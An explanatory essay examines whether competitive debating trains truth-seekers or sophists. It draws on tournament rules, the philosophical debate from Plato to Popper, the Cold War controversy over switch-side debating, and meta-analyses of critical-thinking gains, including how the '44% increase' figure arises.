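# Does practice in competitive debating make people better truth-seekers or better sophists?

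## What competitive debating is and what counts as truth-seeking

In competitive debating, speakers argue for or against a motion, which is a statement usually about politics or ethics, and adjudicators decide who argued better. Many schools and universities have debating clubs that send teams to tournaments. Tournament organisers assign the sides, so a speaker may have to spend seven minutes defending a motion she thinks is plainly false.

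Supporters value competitive debating as training in critical thinking, the ability to analyse and evaluate arguments and evidence. But a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Formal Debates*, likens formal debates to lawsuits, which people enter to win a case and not to get at the truth. The disagreement matters outside debating clubs because some debaters go on to hold power. The economists Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele note in *Self-Persuasion* (2021) that Boris Johnson and Michael Gove both presided over the Oxford Union, a famous debating society.

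### One round, from motion to ranking

The largest tournament is the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC). Its 2026 edition, in Sofia, drew more than 320 teams, according to *Sydney und Belgrade gewinnen WUDC 2026* (2026) on the German debating site Achte Minute. WUDC uses the British Parliamentary format, and its *Debating and Judging Manual* contains the rules. Senior adjudicators compiled the manual for the 2015 championship, and their successors have amended it since, most recently for Sofia.

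The first motion in Sofia was "This House Believes That Bulgaria should adopt a progressive tax system". The debaters learned from a short note that Bulgaria taxes income at a flat 10% above a minimum threshold. The organisers announce the motion to everyone at the same time, along with the draw, which lists each team's room and position. Each room has four teams of two speakers, with two teams for the motion and two against.

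The draw is nearly random, though debaters usually just call it random. According to *Draw Generation (BP)*, the documentation for a program called Tabbycat that produces such draws, the program favours positions that a team has had less often in earlier rounds, then picks at random among the draws that balance positions equally well. A team's side therefore depends partly on its history in the tournament, but not on its members' opinions on the motion.

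The teams then have 15 minutes to prepare. Partners may confer only with each other and may not look anything up online, so they must build their case from what they already know and can work out.

Eight speeches of seven minutes follow, alternating between the sides, which takes about an hour. During the middle five minutes of a speech, opponents may stand and offer a question or comment of up to 15 seconds, and the speaker should accept at least one. The second team on each side must support its side with new arguments consistent with what the first team said, while also competing against that team, because the adjudicators rank all four teams.

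When the speeches end, the debaters leave and the judges have 15 minutes to agree on a ranking of the teams from first to fourth, without ties. If the judges can't agree, they vote. First place earns three team points, second two, third one and fourth none. Each speaker also gets a score between 50 and 100, with 75 meant for an average speech. The Sydney pair who won in Sofia had 24 of a possible 27 team points after the nine preliminary rounds.

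Panels rank teams by how persuasive they are. WUDC asks adjudicators to listen as an imagined "ordinary intelligent voter" who reads the news widely, has no opinion on the motion yet and does not fall for sophistry. They must set aside their own expertise, and they may not complete a team's argument or rebut a claim that its opponents left unanswered. A plausible falsehood that nobody in the debate challenges can therefore help a team. The last preliminary motion in Sofia was a prediction that the developing world would become more democratic over the next decade. Panels had 15 minutes to rank the teams, and their rankings will stand whether or not the prediction has come true by the mid-2030s.

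### Policy debate

American policy debate rewards a different kind of preparation, because teams spend a whole school year on a single motion. For 2026–27, the national federation of state high-school associations (NFHS, 2026) announced a motion on whether the federal government should establish national health insurance. Two teams of two meet in each round. In the high-school version that *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013) describes, every debater gives an eight-minute speech to build or attack a case, then a five-minute rebuttal, with three-minute cross-examinations in between. Much of the evidence consists of "cards", quotations from published authorities that the debaters have collected over months.

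Policy debate teams argue for a motion in some rounds and against it in others, whatever they believe. This is called switch-side debating. A debater who attacks national health insurance in one round will defend it in the next, and needs to have read enough to do both well. British Parliamentary teams also change sides, but the motion changes every round, so a team that opposed progressive taxation in Sofia never had to defend it. If debating affects people's beliefs, the two formats may affect them differently.

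### Truth-seeking and sophistry as things one can observe

Truth-seeking is reasoning so that one's beliefs become more accurate and one's confidence matches the evidence. Sophistry is skill at making a position persuasive whether or not it is true. People mostly use these words to praise or blame, but each can also name something researchers could measure.

For truth-seeking, the researcher needs questions with known answers and a way to get honest probabilities out of people. Schwardmann and colleagues did this at four tournaments. They asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100, and paid them in lottery tickets. A debater who reported the number r won a cash prize with probability

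w = 1 − (R − r/100)²

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 80% likely to be true. If she reports 80, her chance of the prize is 96% if the statement is true and 36% if it is false, which by her own estimate averages out at 84%. If she exaggerates and reports 100, the average drops to 80%. If she hedges and reports 50, it drops to 75%. Honesty pays best, at least on paper. Economists still argue about whether people respond to such rules as the theory predicts.

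A rule like this rewards accuracy and penalises poor calibration, which is a mismatch between stated confidence and how often one is right. About 80% of the statements that a well-calibrated person rates at 80% turn out to be true. Calibration alone is of little use, though, because someone who answers "50%" to every item on a list where half the items are true is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them.

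Measuring sophistry requires a different set-up. A researcher could have the same person argue for some true claims and some false ones, without telling listeners which are which, and record how much the listeners change their minds. Most teachers would be glad to have taught a speaker to be much more convincing when she is right than when she is wrong, but being equally convincing in both cases is sophistry. Tournament results can't distinguish these two kinds of speaker because most motions have no agreed answer.

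Truth-seeking concerns a person's own beliefs and sophistry concerns her ability to change other people's, so debate practice could strengthen both or neither.

### Four things that debating might change

It helps to divide the question further, because a study can easily measure one effect of debating while its readers draw conclusions about another.

Skill in analysing arguments includes spotting a hidden premise or noticing that a statistic doesn't support the claim next to it. Standardised tests of critical thinking try to measure this. Measuring the accuracy and calibration of beliefs requires the kind of test just described, with probabilities and known answers. Willingness to revise a belief can be measured by whether someone changes her view when she meets good evidence against it. This willingness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a person who agrees with whoever spoke last revises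 all the time without getting closer to the truth. Power to persuade others has to be measured by its effect on listeners.

Ines, an invented student, can find 12 of the 20 flaws a tester has planted in a set of arguments when she joins her university's debating society. She can win over 10 of 100 undecided listeners. On factual questions about politics, she usually says she is 70% sure, and she is right 70% of the time. Two years later, she finds 17 of the 20 flaws and wins over 25 of the 100 listeners. But she now usually says she is 90% sure, and she is right 65% of the time. Under the lottery rule above, her average chance of the prize has fallen from 79% to 71%.

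Ines has become better at analysis and persuasion while her beliefs have got worse, and a critical-thinking test would show only the improvement. She now finds flaws in arguments quickly, but she looks for them mainly in the arguments of people who disagree with her. She can answer an objection to her own view within seconds, and she has started to mistake having a reply for being right.

### Myside bias and motivated reasoning

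Ines's lopsided search for holes is an example of myside bias, the tendency to find, produce and favour reasons for the side one already holds. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), a review of research on the bias, the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reported that its size has very little relation to intelligence. University students with higher IQs are no less prone to it, according to *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the same research group published by the British Psychological Society. These findings make Ines believable, since they show that intelligence doesn't protect people from one-sided reasoning, though debate training might work differently.

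Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. It often occurs with myside bias, a pattern in how people treat the two sides of a question, and is one possible cause of it. But a person may also favour her own side simply because the arguments for it come to mind more easily, even if she has no wish for it to be true. People can also engage in motivated reasoning without taking a side in a dispute. Schwardmann and colleagues cite, for example, people who avoid a test for a serious disease, apparently to spare themselves the worry, and managers who misremember feedback on their past performance in a way that keeps them overconfident.

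A researcher can test for myside bias by showing people two equally good studies, one that supports their opinion and one that contradicts it, and comparing how harshly they criticise each. Testing for motivated reasoning requires changing what people want, for example by giving them a reason to hope for one answer, and seeing whether their conclusions change to match.

A tournament gives debaters such a reason every round. A speaker may have no opinion about golden shares or hybrid warfare, both subjects in Sofia, until the draw assigns her a side to win with. WUDC tells debaters that they cannot reliably judge a debate they spoke in, partly because anyone focused on winning from one side looks at the other side's arguments for their weaknesses. WUDC says this applies even to the best adjudicators when they compete.

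### Who becomes a debater

If debaters do better than their classmates on a test, they may have been better before they started debating. A selection effect is a difference between debaters and others that existed before any debating and helped decide who joined. Beth Schueler and Katherine Larned report several such differences in Boston's public schools in Education Next's *Resolved* (2024). Students who joined a debate team already had higher elementary school reading scores and better attendance than classmates who never joined, but they were also more likely to be economically disadvantaged. Schueler and Larned used several comparisons to account for selection, but could not fully rule out that it explained some or all of the debaters' higher rates of graduation and college entry.

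Random assignment removes this kind of selection effect, but what a researcher learns depends on what she randomises. At a tournament, a random draw assigns some debaters to defend a motion and others to oppose it. Everyone chose to take up debating, and the two groups have, on average, the same talent and prior opinions. If their beliefs about the motion differ after the 15 minutes of preparation, the side they had to prepare must be the cause. Schwardmann and colleagues used this comparison to test for self-persuasion, a shift in one's own beliefs towards a position that one has to defend. By itself, though, the comparison can't show what years of debating do to a person, because both groups are debaters.

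To find out how debating practice affects truth-seeking, someone would have to randomise the training. For example, a researcher could admit 100 of 200 applicants to a debating programme by lottery and test all 200 a year later. A difference between the groups would be an effect of the programme, but it would not be clear which part had produced it, since the students would have read a lot, practised public speaking and been coached, as well as defending sides they disliked. The result might also not hold for students who had never wanted to join.

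### Reading an effect size

Studies of debating use many different tests, and a three-point gain on one of them is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Researchers therefore often report a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average.

If students average 50 points on a reading test with a standard deviation of 10, and scores follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of the students score between 40 and 60. If a group of debaters averages 53, the 3-point difference divided by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.3. The average debater then scores higher than about 62% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

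In Boston, Schueler and Larned found that students' reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in years when they debated. That effect size equals 1.3 points on the imaginary test, enough to lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The researchers put it at about two thirds of a typical year of learning, which implies that a whole year of school raises reading scores by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

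The effect size depends on the spread of scores as much as on the gain. If the same three-point advantage turned up among students whose scores had a standard deviation of 5, the effect size would be 0.6, although nobody had learned any more. A study of students with similar scores can therefore report a larger effect than a study of a mixed group for the same improvement.

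## The argument over whether a contest in persuasion can serve truth

People were arguing about debating long before anyone calculated an effect size for it. In October 2019 the philosopher Jonathan Ellis and the law student Francesca Hovagimian restated the case against it in a newspaper commentary, *Are school debate competitions bad for our political discourse?*, which ran in the New York Times and The Salt Lake Tribune. They noted that Richard Nixon, Ted Cruz, Bill Clinton and Elizabeth Warren had all been on school debate teams, and suggested that debating may contribute to the closed-minded way Americans now talk about politics. Their charge has three premises:

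1. Debaters start from a conclusion they did not choose and work backwards to the arguments for it.
2. Adjudicators reward them for defending that conclusion well.
3. People carry the habits that win them rewards into the rest of their lives.

If all three are true, debate trains people in biased reasoning. Ellis and Hovagimian grant that lawyers need to reason this way, and that a student who prepares both sides may find more merit in an opposing view than she expected. But they argue that she gets no practice in asking what she should believe, or in listening to someone who might change her mind, because she listens for something to attack.

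### The charge from Plato to Quine

Plato made similar complaints in the fourth century BC about the sophists, travelling teachers who charged for lessons in argument and public speaking. In his dialogue *Gorgias*, the celebrated rhetoric teacher Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into treatment when his brother, a doctor, could not. He adds that a trained speaker could beat a doctor to a medical post if a public assembly made the choice. Socrates replies that the speaker has this advantage only among people who know as little about medicine as the speaker does. He compares rhetoric to pastry-making, which passes for knowledge of what is good for the body but aims only to please. Gorgias argues that a rhetoric teacher is no more to blame for a pupil's misuse of the skill than a boxing teacher is when a pupil hits his father.

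Plato's *Euthydemus* is closer to a debating contest. Two brothers who used to teach fighting in armour now teach people to refute whatever anyone says. They ask a boy called Cleinias whether the wise or the ignorant learn, and refute him whichever answer he gives. Later they argue that another man's dog is his father, because the dog is a father and the dog is his. Judges at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) would probably reject that argument. But the brothers' technique works as well against true answers as against false ones, and Cleinias comes away knowing no more about learning than before.

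Former president Theodore Roosevelt objected on different grounds. In a chapter of his autobiography that a magazine printed in 1913, he wrote that he was "exceedingly glad" not to have done this kind of debating at Harvard. He accepted that lawyers must argue for whoever hires them, but on political and social questions he wanted colleges to produce young men with "ardent convictions on the side of the right". He thought that assigning sides taught them that their convictions had nothing to do with their arguments. The dispute continued in *The New Republic* and a journal of public speaking in 1915, according to the notes to a later history by the communication scholars Hicks and Greene.

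The logician Willard Van Orman Quine, whom Ellis and Hovagimian quote, complained that school debate puts persuasion above truth. He thought a good debater's strength lies in "his skill in defending a preconception come what may".

Roosevelt and Quine had nearly opposite fears about debating. Roosevelt feared that debaters would hold their convictions too loosely, and Quine feared that they would refuse to give up their preconceptions. A person could have both faults if he were flexible about debate motions but immovable about his own politics. Still, the claim that debating makes people sophists covers at least these two predictions, and evidence for one could easily be evidence against the other.

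### The defence: Aristotle, Mill and Popper

In the *Topics*, Aristotle writes that if we can raise difficulties on both sides of a question, we will more easily see what is true and what is false in it. He adds in the *Rhetoric* that we should be able to argue opposite sides in order to understand the matter and answer people who argue unfairly, not to persuade others of what is bad. The practice is older than Aristotle. Mitchell, in *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science*, traces switch-side debating to what the sophist Protagoras called *dissoi logoi*, the airing of several sides of a hard question to stimulate thought.

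John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who knows only her own side of a case knows little even about that. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that scientists are often attached to their theories, and that science is objective because they criticise one another in public, not because each of them is impartial. He later argued that stubbornness can be useful in science, because if a theory's supporters gave it up at the first objection, nobody would find out how strong it was.

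Defenders of debating can build an argument of their own from these materials:

1. People who meet the best arguments on both sides judge better than people who meet only one.
2. Critics find mistakes that the people who made them overlook.
3. Switching sides loosens a debater's attachment to any one of them.

From these they conclude that competitive debate serves the truth, even though nobody in the room is trying to find it.

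Mill would have had reservations about competitive debating, because he wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest. A speaker assigned her side by a draw 15 minutes earlier is a poor substitute. Popper criticized debating societies in his essay *The Myth of the Framework* for teaching people to want to win. He wrote that victory in a critical discussion is worth nothing, while even a small gain in clarity is worth a great deal.

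### A good exchange doesn't need good truth-seekers

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to close its main street to cars, and ten considerations matter, six in favour and four against. A councillor who looks into the question alone may stop after finding four or five, most of them on the side she already liked. So the council asks one official to build the strongest case for closing the street and another the strongest case for keeping it open. Each finds nearly everything on her own side, and the councillors hear all or nearly all ten.

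Neither official had to be fair-minded for this to work. After a week of looking for reasons on one side, each may well have a less balanced view than before. Mill conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more partisan, and thought that its benefit goes to calmer people who listen.

The arrangement also depends on the speakers being about equally skilled and on someone catching false claims. If one official is a much better speaker, her four reasons may sound weightier than the other's six. If she gets a fact wrong and her opponent misses it, the council will probably believe her.

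Mitchell describes US government agencies that build structured debates into intelligence assessment and policy planning. In 2008, college policy debaters took part in the Water Wars Debates, hosted by the Environmental Protection Agency. Steiner and Panetta of the University of Georgia write in *Policy Debate Training*, a reply to Ellis and Hovagimian, that the agency reported the arguments had been a positive contribution. But the agency was judging what its officials got out of the event, which doesn't show whether the students became more open-minded, less so, or didn't change.

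Much of the classical defence has the same limit. Popper's account of criticism and Mill's argument about the calm listener explain how people could learn from watching a contest. Only the claim about switching sides concerns how debating affects the debaters, and that claim can't rest on Mill's or Popper's authority.

### The controversy over debating both sides

American teachers of speech argued over that claim between 1954 and 1966. College debates had once drawn large, partisan crowds. By the 1950s most took place at tournaments, in front of a single expert judge, and tournaments usually required switch-side debating.

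The national debate motion for 1954–55 was that the United States should extend diplomatic recognition to the communist government of China. Ronald Walter Greene and Darrin Hicks report in *Debating Conviction* that the military academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to debate it, as did Roanoke College and a group of teachers' colleges. Some people feared that students who spoke for recognition would persuade themselves and become more open to communist propaganda. The academies had a different problem, since a cadet arguing for recognition would be opposing US foreign policy in uniform. At least one debate director kept his students off the affirmative side in case someone mistook them for communist sympathisers and had them investigated.

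The president of the national speech association declined to change the motion. Princeton's debate panel called support for the ban "an ominous imitation of the Kremlin". At this stage, people were mostly arguing about whether students should be allowed to debate the motion at all. The ethics of making the same student argue both sides became the central issue only after Senator Joseph McCarthy, the best-known hunter of suspected communists, lost his influence.

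In a 1957 article, *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides*, Richard Murphy argued that it was wrong for tournaments to require students to argue both sides of a question. He regarded debate as a form of public speaking and held that a "public statement is a public commitment". By that standard, a student who spoke for a policy on Friday and against it on Saturday had said something in public that she didn't mean. Murphy's opponents compared a debate round to a laboratory, where students could safely try out arguments and beliefs.

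Murphy's ideal speaker resembles the one in a model by the philosopher Trudy Govier. The encyclopedia entry *Argumentative Ethics* explains that, in this model, someone who holds a claim thinks it correct, so she must think its denial incorrect and the people who hold that denial mistaken. For Govier, this is how opposition enters even a polite argument. Tournament debaters don't fit the model, because a draw assigns their sides and a speaker may agree with everything her opponent says.

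In 1966 Dennis Day reversed Murphy's objection. He argued that the danger to democracy came from too much conviction, in the form of true believers who rise to power, and that the best remedy was to require students to argue against what they believed. They would learn to put other people's convictions into words and become committed to debate itself as a way for a democracy to make decisions. Greene and Hicks call this a transfer of conviction from a belief, such as one about China, to the procedure for deciding the question.

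Day and Roosevelt roughly agreed that debating would make a student less attached to her opinions. Roosevelt thought this would ruin her as a citizen, while Day thought it would make her one. They disagreed about values, but their shared prediction is factual. If students become more confident in their opinions after two years of debating, both men were wrong.

Greene and Hicks are suspicious of Day's solution. They argue that it suited Cold War America, which wanted to present free speech as proof of its superiority, and that the detachment debaters learn resembles the impartiality that professional experts claim as a mark of their class. Some Black debaters and scholars have since objected more sharply. Lawrence Grandpre argues that debaters treat Black suffering as a reason for or against a policy, valuable if it wins the round, rather than as a reality they must deal with. White students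 can even use Black radical writers against Black opponents. If so, detachment from the subject is much harder on some students than on others, whatever it does for their reasoning.

According to Greene and Hicks, debaters had accepted the practice of arguing both sides long before anyone had a settled justification for it.

### Skill in argument and the character of a fair-minded arguer

Recent philosophers have terms for the suspicion that debating could improve someone's arguments without improving her character. In *Competitive debates and argumentative virtues*, José Ángel Gascón of the University of Murcia divides the virtues of a good arguer into two kinds. Reliabilist virtues are close to skills: making sound arguments, assessing other people's correctly, raising accurate objections and following the rules of a discussion. An observer can recognise them from what the arguer produces.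 Responsibilist virtues are character traits such as intellectual humility, honesty and open-mindedness, and they depend on the arguer's motives.

Suppose a debater always states her opponent's case in its strongest form. Her coach has told her that adjudicators penalise people who attack a caricature. Her habit makes her skilful, but a transcript of the round would not show whether she is also fair-minded. She is fair-minded only if she would do the same with nobody keeping score, because she wants to know whether her opponent is right.

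Gascón thinks debates probably build the skills. Debaters want to win, and adjudicators look for relevant and well-supported arguments, so debaters work at producing them. He is much less confident about character, because people can follow a rule without sharing the value behind it. He observes that most people pay their taxes for reasons other than those that justify taxation. He finds the same gap in *munāẓara*, a tradition of debate that flourished in the Muslim world from the 13th century. Its scholars discussed the order in which an opponent should question a premise, attack an inference and argue for the contrary view. They defended each order by appeal to a value such as reliability, but a debater could follow it just to avoid a penalty.

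Rules may do little for character, but Gascón sees a danger in the goal of a contest. Debaters aim to win and can't change their position during the round. The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini, whom he cites, warns that people may come to admire steadfastness and arrogance when the point is to find a winner. Gascón also worries that students will learn from a two-sided format to expect two sides to every question, even one with five reasonable answers or only one. He considers the evidence on how debating affects character inconclusive.

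An older reply is that people acquire a character by acting as though they already had it. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we become just by doing just things. A student who spends four years stating her opponents' views fairly, at first to win points, might keep doing it when no points are at stake. But she will also have spent four years never conceding a round, and Aristotle's theory gives no reason to expect only her good habits to last.

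### Replies to the charge

Steiner and Panetta object that Ellis and Hovagimian look only at the tournament round, when most of a policy debater's work happens elsewhere. Debaters start from a fixed conclusion for the hour or so that a round lasts, but they spend many more hours over a season reading law reviews and academic journals, checking how credible their sources are, and meeting to discuss which arguments stand up. They also don't have to treat the motion as a yes-or-no question. On a motion to legalise recreational drugs, for example, the opposing team may offer a different and supposedly better way to legalise them.

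This correction is fair, but it applies only to policy debate, since British Parliamentary teams don't spend months on one motion. And when a policy team looks for an alternative plan, it is usually still looking for one that can beat the other side.

How bad that is depends on how often the winning argument is also the better one. Gascón cites Aristotle's claim that people "have a natural disposition for the true". If so, adjudicators who imagine a reasonable listener would tend to reward good reasoning. Debaters are less hopeful. Gabe Rusk and Numair Razzak, in *In Defense of Debate*, admit that competitors speak ever faster, use more jargon and claim that "all roads lead to thermonuclear war". In the National Debate Coaches Association's *Debate and the Virtue of Intellectual Integrity*, an insider complains about "sovereignty" positions, which hold that because the state must be sovereign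 we should do whatever it wants. The insider says that nobody believes this, but that debate culture gives such positions a great deal of credit. These complaints can't establish how common the problem is. Perhaps sound arguments usually win, and a few absurd ones survive because opponents haven't prepared an answer.

The weakest premise in the charge is that debaters carry tournament habits into the rest of life. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, replied that Ellis and Hovagimian give no evidence that Ted Cruz or Elizabeth Warren reasons with more bias than politicians and commentators who never debated, such as Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders or Rachel Maddow. It blames partisan talk on self-serving bias, which affects everyone. The list of famous debaters proves very little because it could be the result of a selection effect, since ambitious, talkative teenagers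 tend to like both debating and politics. Gascón argues in a similar way when he points out that Americans elected Trump after decades of debating, though he says this isn't conclusive.

People can also play roles without turning into them. A poker player who bluffs all evening doesn't necessarily lie to her family. Knowing that her side was assigned by draw might keep a debater from being changed by arguing for it, but it might not, since defending a position means spending time with the reasons for it. Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether preparing a side shifts debaters' beliefs towards it, but a shift on one motion over one weekend would be far from a lasting habit of mind.

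The defenders' case also depends on habits carrying over from debate rounds to the rest of life. If none do, then debaters don't keep the tolerance that Steiner and Panetta say they acquire. Ethics Unwrapped asks its opponents for evidence but offers none for its own claim that debate teaches openness to changing one's mind "in spades". It also concedes that debaters know they should be open-minded but may ignore this because of self-serving bias, which is close to what the critics fear. Either side could be right about which habits carry over, but neither can fairly demand evidence from the other without offering its own.

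### Replies to the claim about switching sides

Steiner and Panetta give the fullest version of this claim. A debater who will have to defend her opponents' position next round must listen well enough to do so. She also can't take the contest personally, since she knows she will argue against her convictions sooner or later. If she argued only one side all year, they say, she would come to identify with it and see the other only as something to discredit.

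Rusk and Razzak add that few people ever have to argue convincingly against their own beliefs. They cite a high-school motion on whether the government should put reducing its debt ahead of economic growth. Depending on where she grew up, a student might never otherwise have read the best argument for a balanced budget. They argue that letting her choose a side wouldn't help much, because teams that choose their own positions, as in a rival contest called the Ethics Bowl, will drift towards what people like them already think.

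It seems plausible that this improves a student's understanding of the other side, but it's less clear whether it changes how she holds her own view. Rusk and Razzak liken switching sides to red-teaming, in which a military group plays the enemy to find the weak points in a plan. A red team makes the plan stronger but doesn't usually ask whether the war is a good idea. Similarly, a student who has argued against her own politics 20 times may have learned 20 objections and how to answer each one, without reconsidering her politics.

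Switching sides may also require less change in debaters' assumptions than it appears to. In the University of Georgia's *The Project and Switch Side Debate*, a supporter of the practice concedes that policy teams on either side mostly assume that American dominance is good and nuclear war is bad. Few people need practice in defending nuclear war, but the value of American dominance is contested, and teams that assume it on both sides get no practice in doubting it.

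Looser attachment to one's views isn't always an improvement. Debaters often say they have become more modest about politics because they can immediately think of an objection to any policy. But on some questions nearly all the evidence supports one side, and someone who has learned to see a respectable case on both sides of everything will be less sure than they should be. Deborah Tannen, whose criticism of "argument culture" Gascón discusses, uses the example of debates about whether the Holocaust happened.

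### Which premises are open to observation

No experiment can show whether Murphy was right that a public statement commits the speaker, or whether a country needs Roosevelt's citizens with ardent convictions more than Day's detached citizens. Under the rules, debaters start from an assigned conclusion. The only open question there is how much of their time they spend defending it, which a diary study could answer.

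The other premises are empirical. A researcher could test whether adjudicators reward sound reasoning or mere persuasiveness by holding debates on questions with known answers, assigning sides at random and counting how often the true side wins. A win rate of about half would suggest that arguing the true side gives speakers no advantage. If the true side won nine times in ten, practising to win would be more like practising to be right, although a speaker assigned the false side would still earn points by making it look true.

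Researchers could test whether hearing both sides helps listeners by having some hear one speech and others hear two opposing speeches. All the listeners would state how likely they thought each answer was, before and after. If hearing both sides helps, the group that heard two speeches should end up closer to the truth. To test Popper's idea about criticism, researchers could hide errors in a team's evidence and compare how many the team finds with how many its opponents find.

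Testing the premise that habits spread would require admitting students to a debating programme by lottery and, a year later, testing all the applicants for myside bias on a question where nobody had assigned them a side. Ellis and Hovagimian's argument implies that the debaters would show more of the bias than the applicants who missed out, while Steiner and Panetta's implies that they would show less.

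Testing the effect of switching sides requires debaters who don't switch. Such debaters existed in the 1950s, when some tournaments let schools enter four-person teams that, according to Greene and Hicks, debated only one side of the motion. A modern researcher could assign some students to one side for a whole season, have the rest alternate, and then show everyone new evidence on the motion, some of it strong and some of it weak. If switching only makes people more pliable, the students who alternated will change their views more than the others in response to both kinds. If it makes them better truth-seekers, they will do so only in response to the strong evidence.

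## Do debaters think more critically? Test scores and school records

Researchers who study debaters have mostly used existing measures, such as standardised critical-thinking tests, state reading exams and school transcripts. These let them compare thousands of students cheaply. But a reading exam doesn't measure whether a student is fair to her opponents, so it matters which abilities each measure covers.

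### What a critical-thinking test asks

Researchers in this area often use the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, a multiple-choice test that grew out of work by the psychologist Edward Glaser around 1940. People also use it outside schools. For example, Stone (2017) used it in *Critical Thinking Skills in USAF Developmental Education* to assess US Air Force officers.

The test has five parts. Test-takers judge how likely a statement is to be true given a short passage (inference), whether a statement takes something for granted (recognition of assumptions), whether a conclusion follows strictly from its premises (deduction), whether a conclusion follows beyond reasonable doubt from the information given (interpretation), and whether an argument is strong or weak (evaluation of arguments).

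An inference item might describe a library that began staying open until 10 pm in March and lent 20% more books in April than in February. The test-taker then rates the statement "Most of the extra borrowers came after work" as true, probably true, probably false, false or impossible to judge from the passage. The right answer is "impossible to judge", even though the statement sounds plausible, because the passage gives no borrowing times.

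In the evaluation part, the question might be whether cities should ban private cars from their centres. "Yes, because exhaust fumes there cause serious illness" counts as strong, since it is important and bears directly on the question. "No, because many people enjoy car adverts" counts as weak. Test-takers must treat the factual claim in each argument as true and set aside their own opinion of car bans.

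These instructions make sense because, without them, a high score might only mean that someone knows about air pollution or agrees with the test's author. But they also exclude much of what the dispute over sophistry is about. Students lose no marks for believing false things about exhaust fumes, and those who can set their opinions aside when told to may not do so when they read the news.

Many experts think critical thinking includes that second step. *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a research summary for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht, cites a 1990 definition by a committee of the American Philosophical Association that covers both skills and attitudes, such as a willingness to question things. Researchers have measured the skills far more often. The summary also covers a 2015 meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier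 studies. In its main analysis, 341 studies measured general critical-thinking skills and 25 measured the attitudes.

### Where the "44% increase" comes from

The best-known number in this field comes from a 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researchers Mike Allen, Sandra Berkowitz, Steve Hunt and Allan Louden. They reviewed 17 studies, according to the book chapter *Debate as an educational tool* (2013). The studies covered several kinds of communication training, including "forensics", the American name for competitive speech and debate.

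Allen and colleagues reported correlations, on a scale where 0 means training and test scores are unrelated and 1 means they go together perfectly. The correlation was .18 in longitudinal studies, which test the same people more than once, and .20 in cross-sectional studies, which compare trained and untrained people at one time. Every kind of training was associated with better scores, and forensics had the largest effect.

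The agreement between the two designs is mildly reassuring because they tend to go wrong in different ways. An apparent effect of training may be a selection effect in a cross-sectional study, or the result of ordinary growing up in a longitudinal study that doesn't also follow people who had no training. However, forensics includes events such as prepared speeches, in which nobody argues back, so the top-ranked category was not purely debating.

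Supporters of debating usually quote a different number. DebateUS's web page *Debate is the one thing a machine can't do for a student* shows "+44%" in large type and describes it as an improvement in critical-thinking ability. Allen and colleagues themselves wrote of a 44% increase in ability. They got the figure from the Binomial Effect Size Display, a method for making a correlation easier to picture.

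The method imagines two groups of equal size, one trained and one untrained, and supposes that exactly half of all these people "succeed". The correlation r then gives the success rates:

trained: 0.50 + r/2 = 0.50 + 0.09 = 59%

untrained: 0.50 − r/2 = 0.50 − 0.09 = 41%

If success means scoring in the upper half, 59 of every 100 trained students succeed, compared with 41 of every 100 untrained students. The trained group therefore has 44% more successes (59 / 41 = 1.44). This does not mean that anyone's ability rose by 44%, and the 59 and 41 are not counts of real students.

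The same correlation can be converted into a standardised difference, d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.36 / 0.984 ≈ 0.37

This means the average trained student scores higher than about 64% of untrained students. Suppose a test has 80 questions and untrained students average 50 right answers, with a standard deviation of 9. Trained students would average a little over 53, about 7% more. A 44% rise would take their average to 72, and the average trained student would score higher than about 99% of untrained students.

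The same modest difference in scores can also produce different percentages depending on the pass mark. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with averages 0.37 standard deviations apart, a pass mark halfway between the averages lets about 57% of trained and 43% of untrained students pass, so trained students are 34% more likely to pass. With an easier mark that 95% of trained and 91% of untrained students reach, that advantage shrinks to 5%. With a mark so hard that only 9% and 5% reach it, trained students are roughly twice as likely to pass.

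The .18 is an average over all the kinds of communication training in the longitudinal studies. Forensics had an effect larger than that average, which the 44% does not measure.

### Is 0.37 a lot?

Teachers can raise critical-thinking scores in many ways. In their meta-analysis, Abrami and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which held up across subjects and age groups. The effect of communication training looks slightly larger, at 0.37, but the difference could easily come from the design of the studies. Clearing House Unterricht's table of the meta-analysis's results lists average effects of 0.39 for studies that tested a single group before and after teaching, 0.33 for studies with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 for true experiments.

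In *Developing Critical Thinking Skills in High Ability Adolescents*, Walker and Kettler (2020) tested one group of students before and after a debate curriculum and found a gain of 0.40 on the Cornell Critical Thinking Test. That is about the average gain for programmes evaluated this way, whether or not they involve debating.

Some kinds of teaching did better than others in the meta-analysis. Programmes that combined realistic problems, dialogue and mentoring had an average effect of 0.57, though only 19 studies tested the combination. A good debate team offers all three, since its members argue about actual policies, practise against one another and have a coach. Rostrum's *The Value of Speech Debate and Theatre*, an article defending these activities, attributes the effect mainly to the coach, who can give students more individual feedback than they would get in an ordinary speech class.

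If that's right, students might get much of the benefit without a contest. Abrami and colleagues found effects of about 0.4 for teacher-led discussions, with a whole class or in small groups, which have no assigned sides or winners. Competition may still matter as a motive, since few teenagers would attend guided discussions on Saturdays.

*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another meta-analysis, reports that students' skills and attitudes both improve substantially over a normal college experience. It adds that efforts to build critical thinking into a whole curriculum don't necessarily produce further long-term gains. A researcher who tested college debaters in their first and final years would therefore expect to see progress even if debating did nothing.

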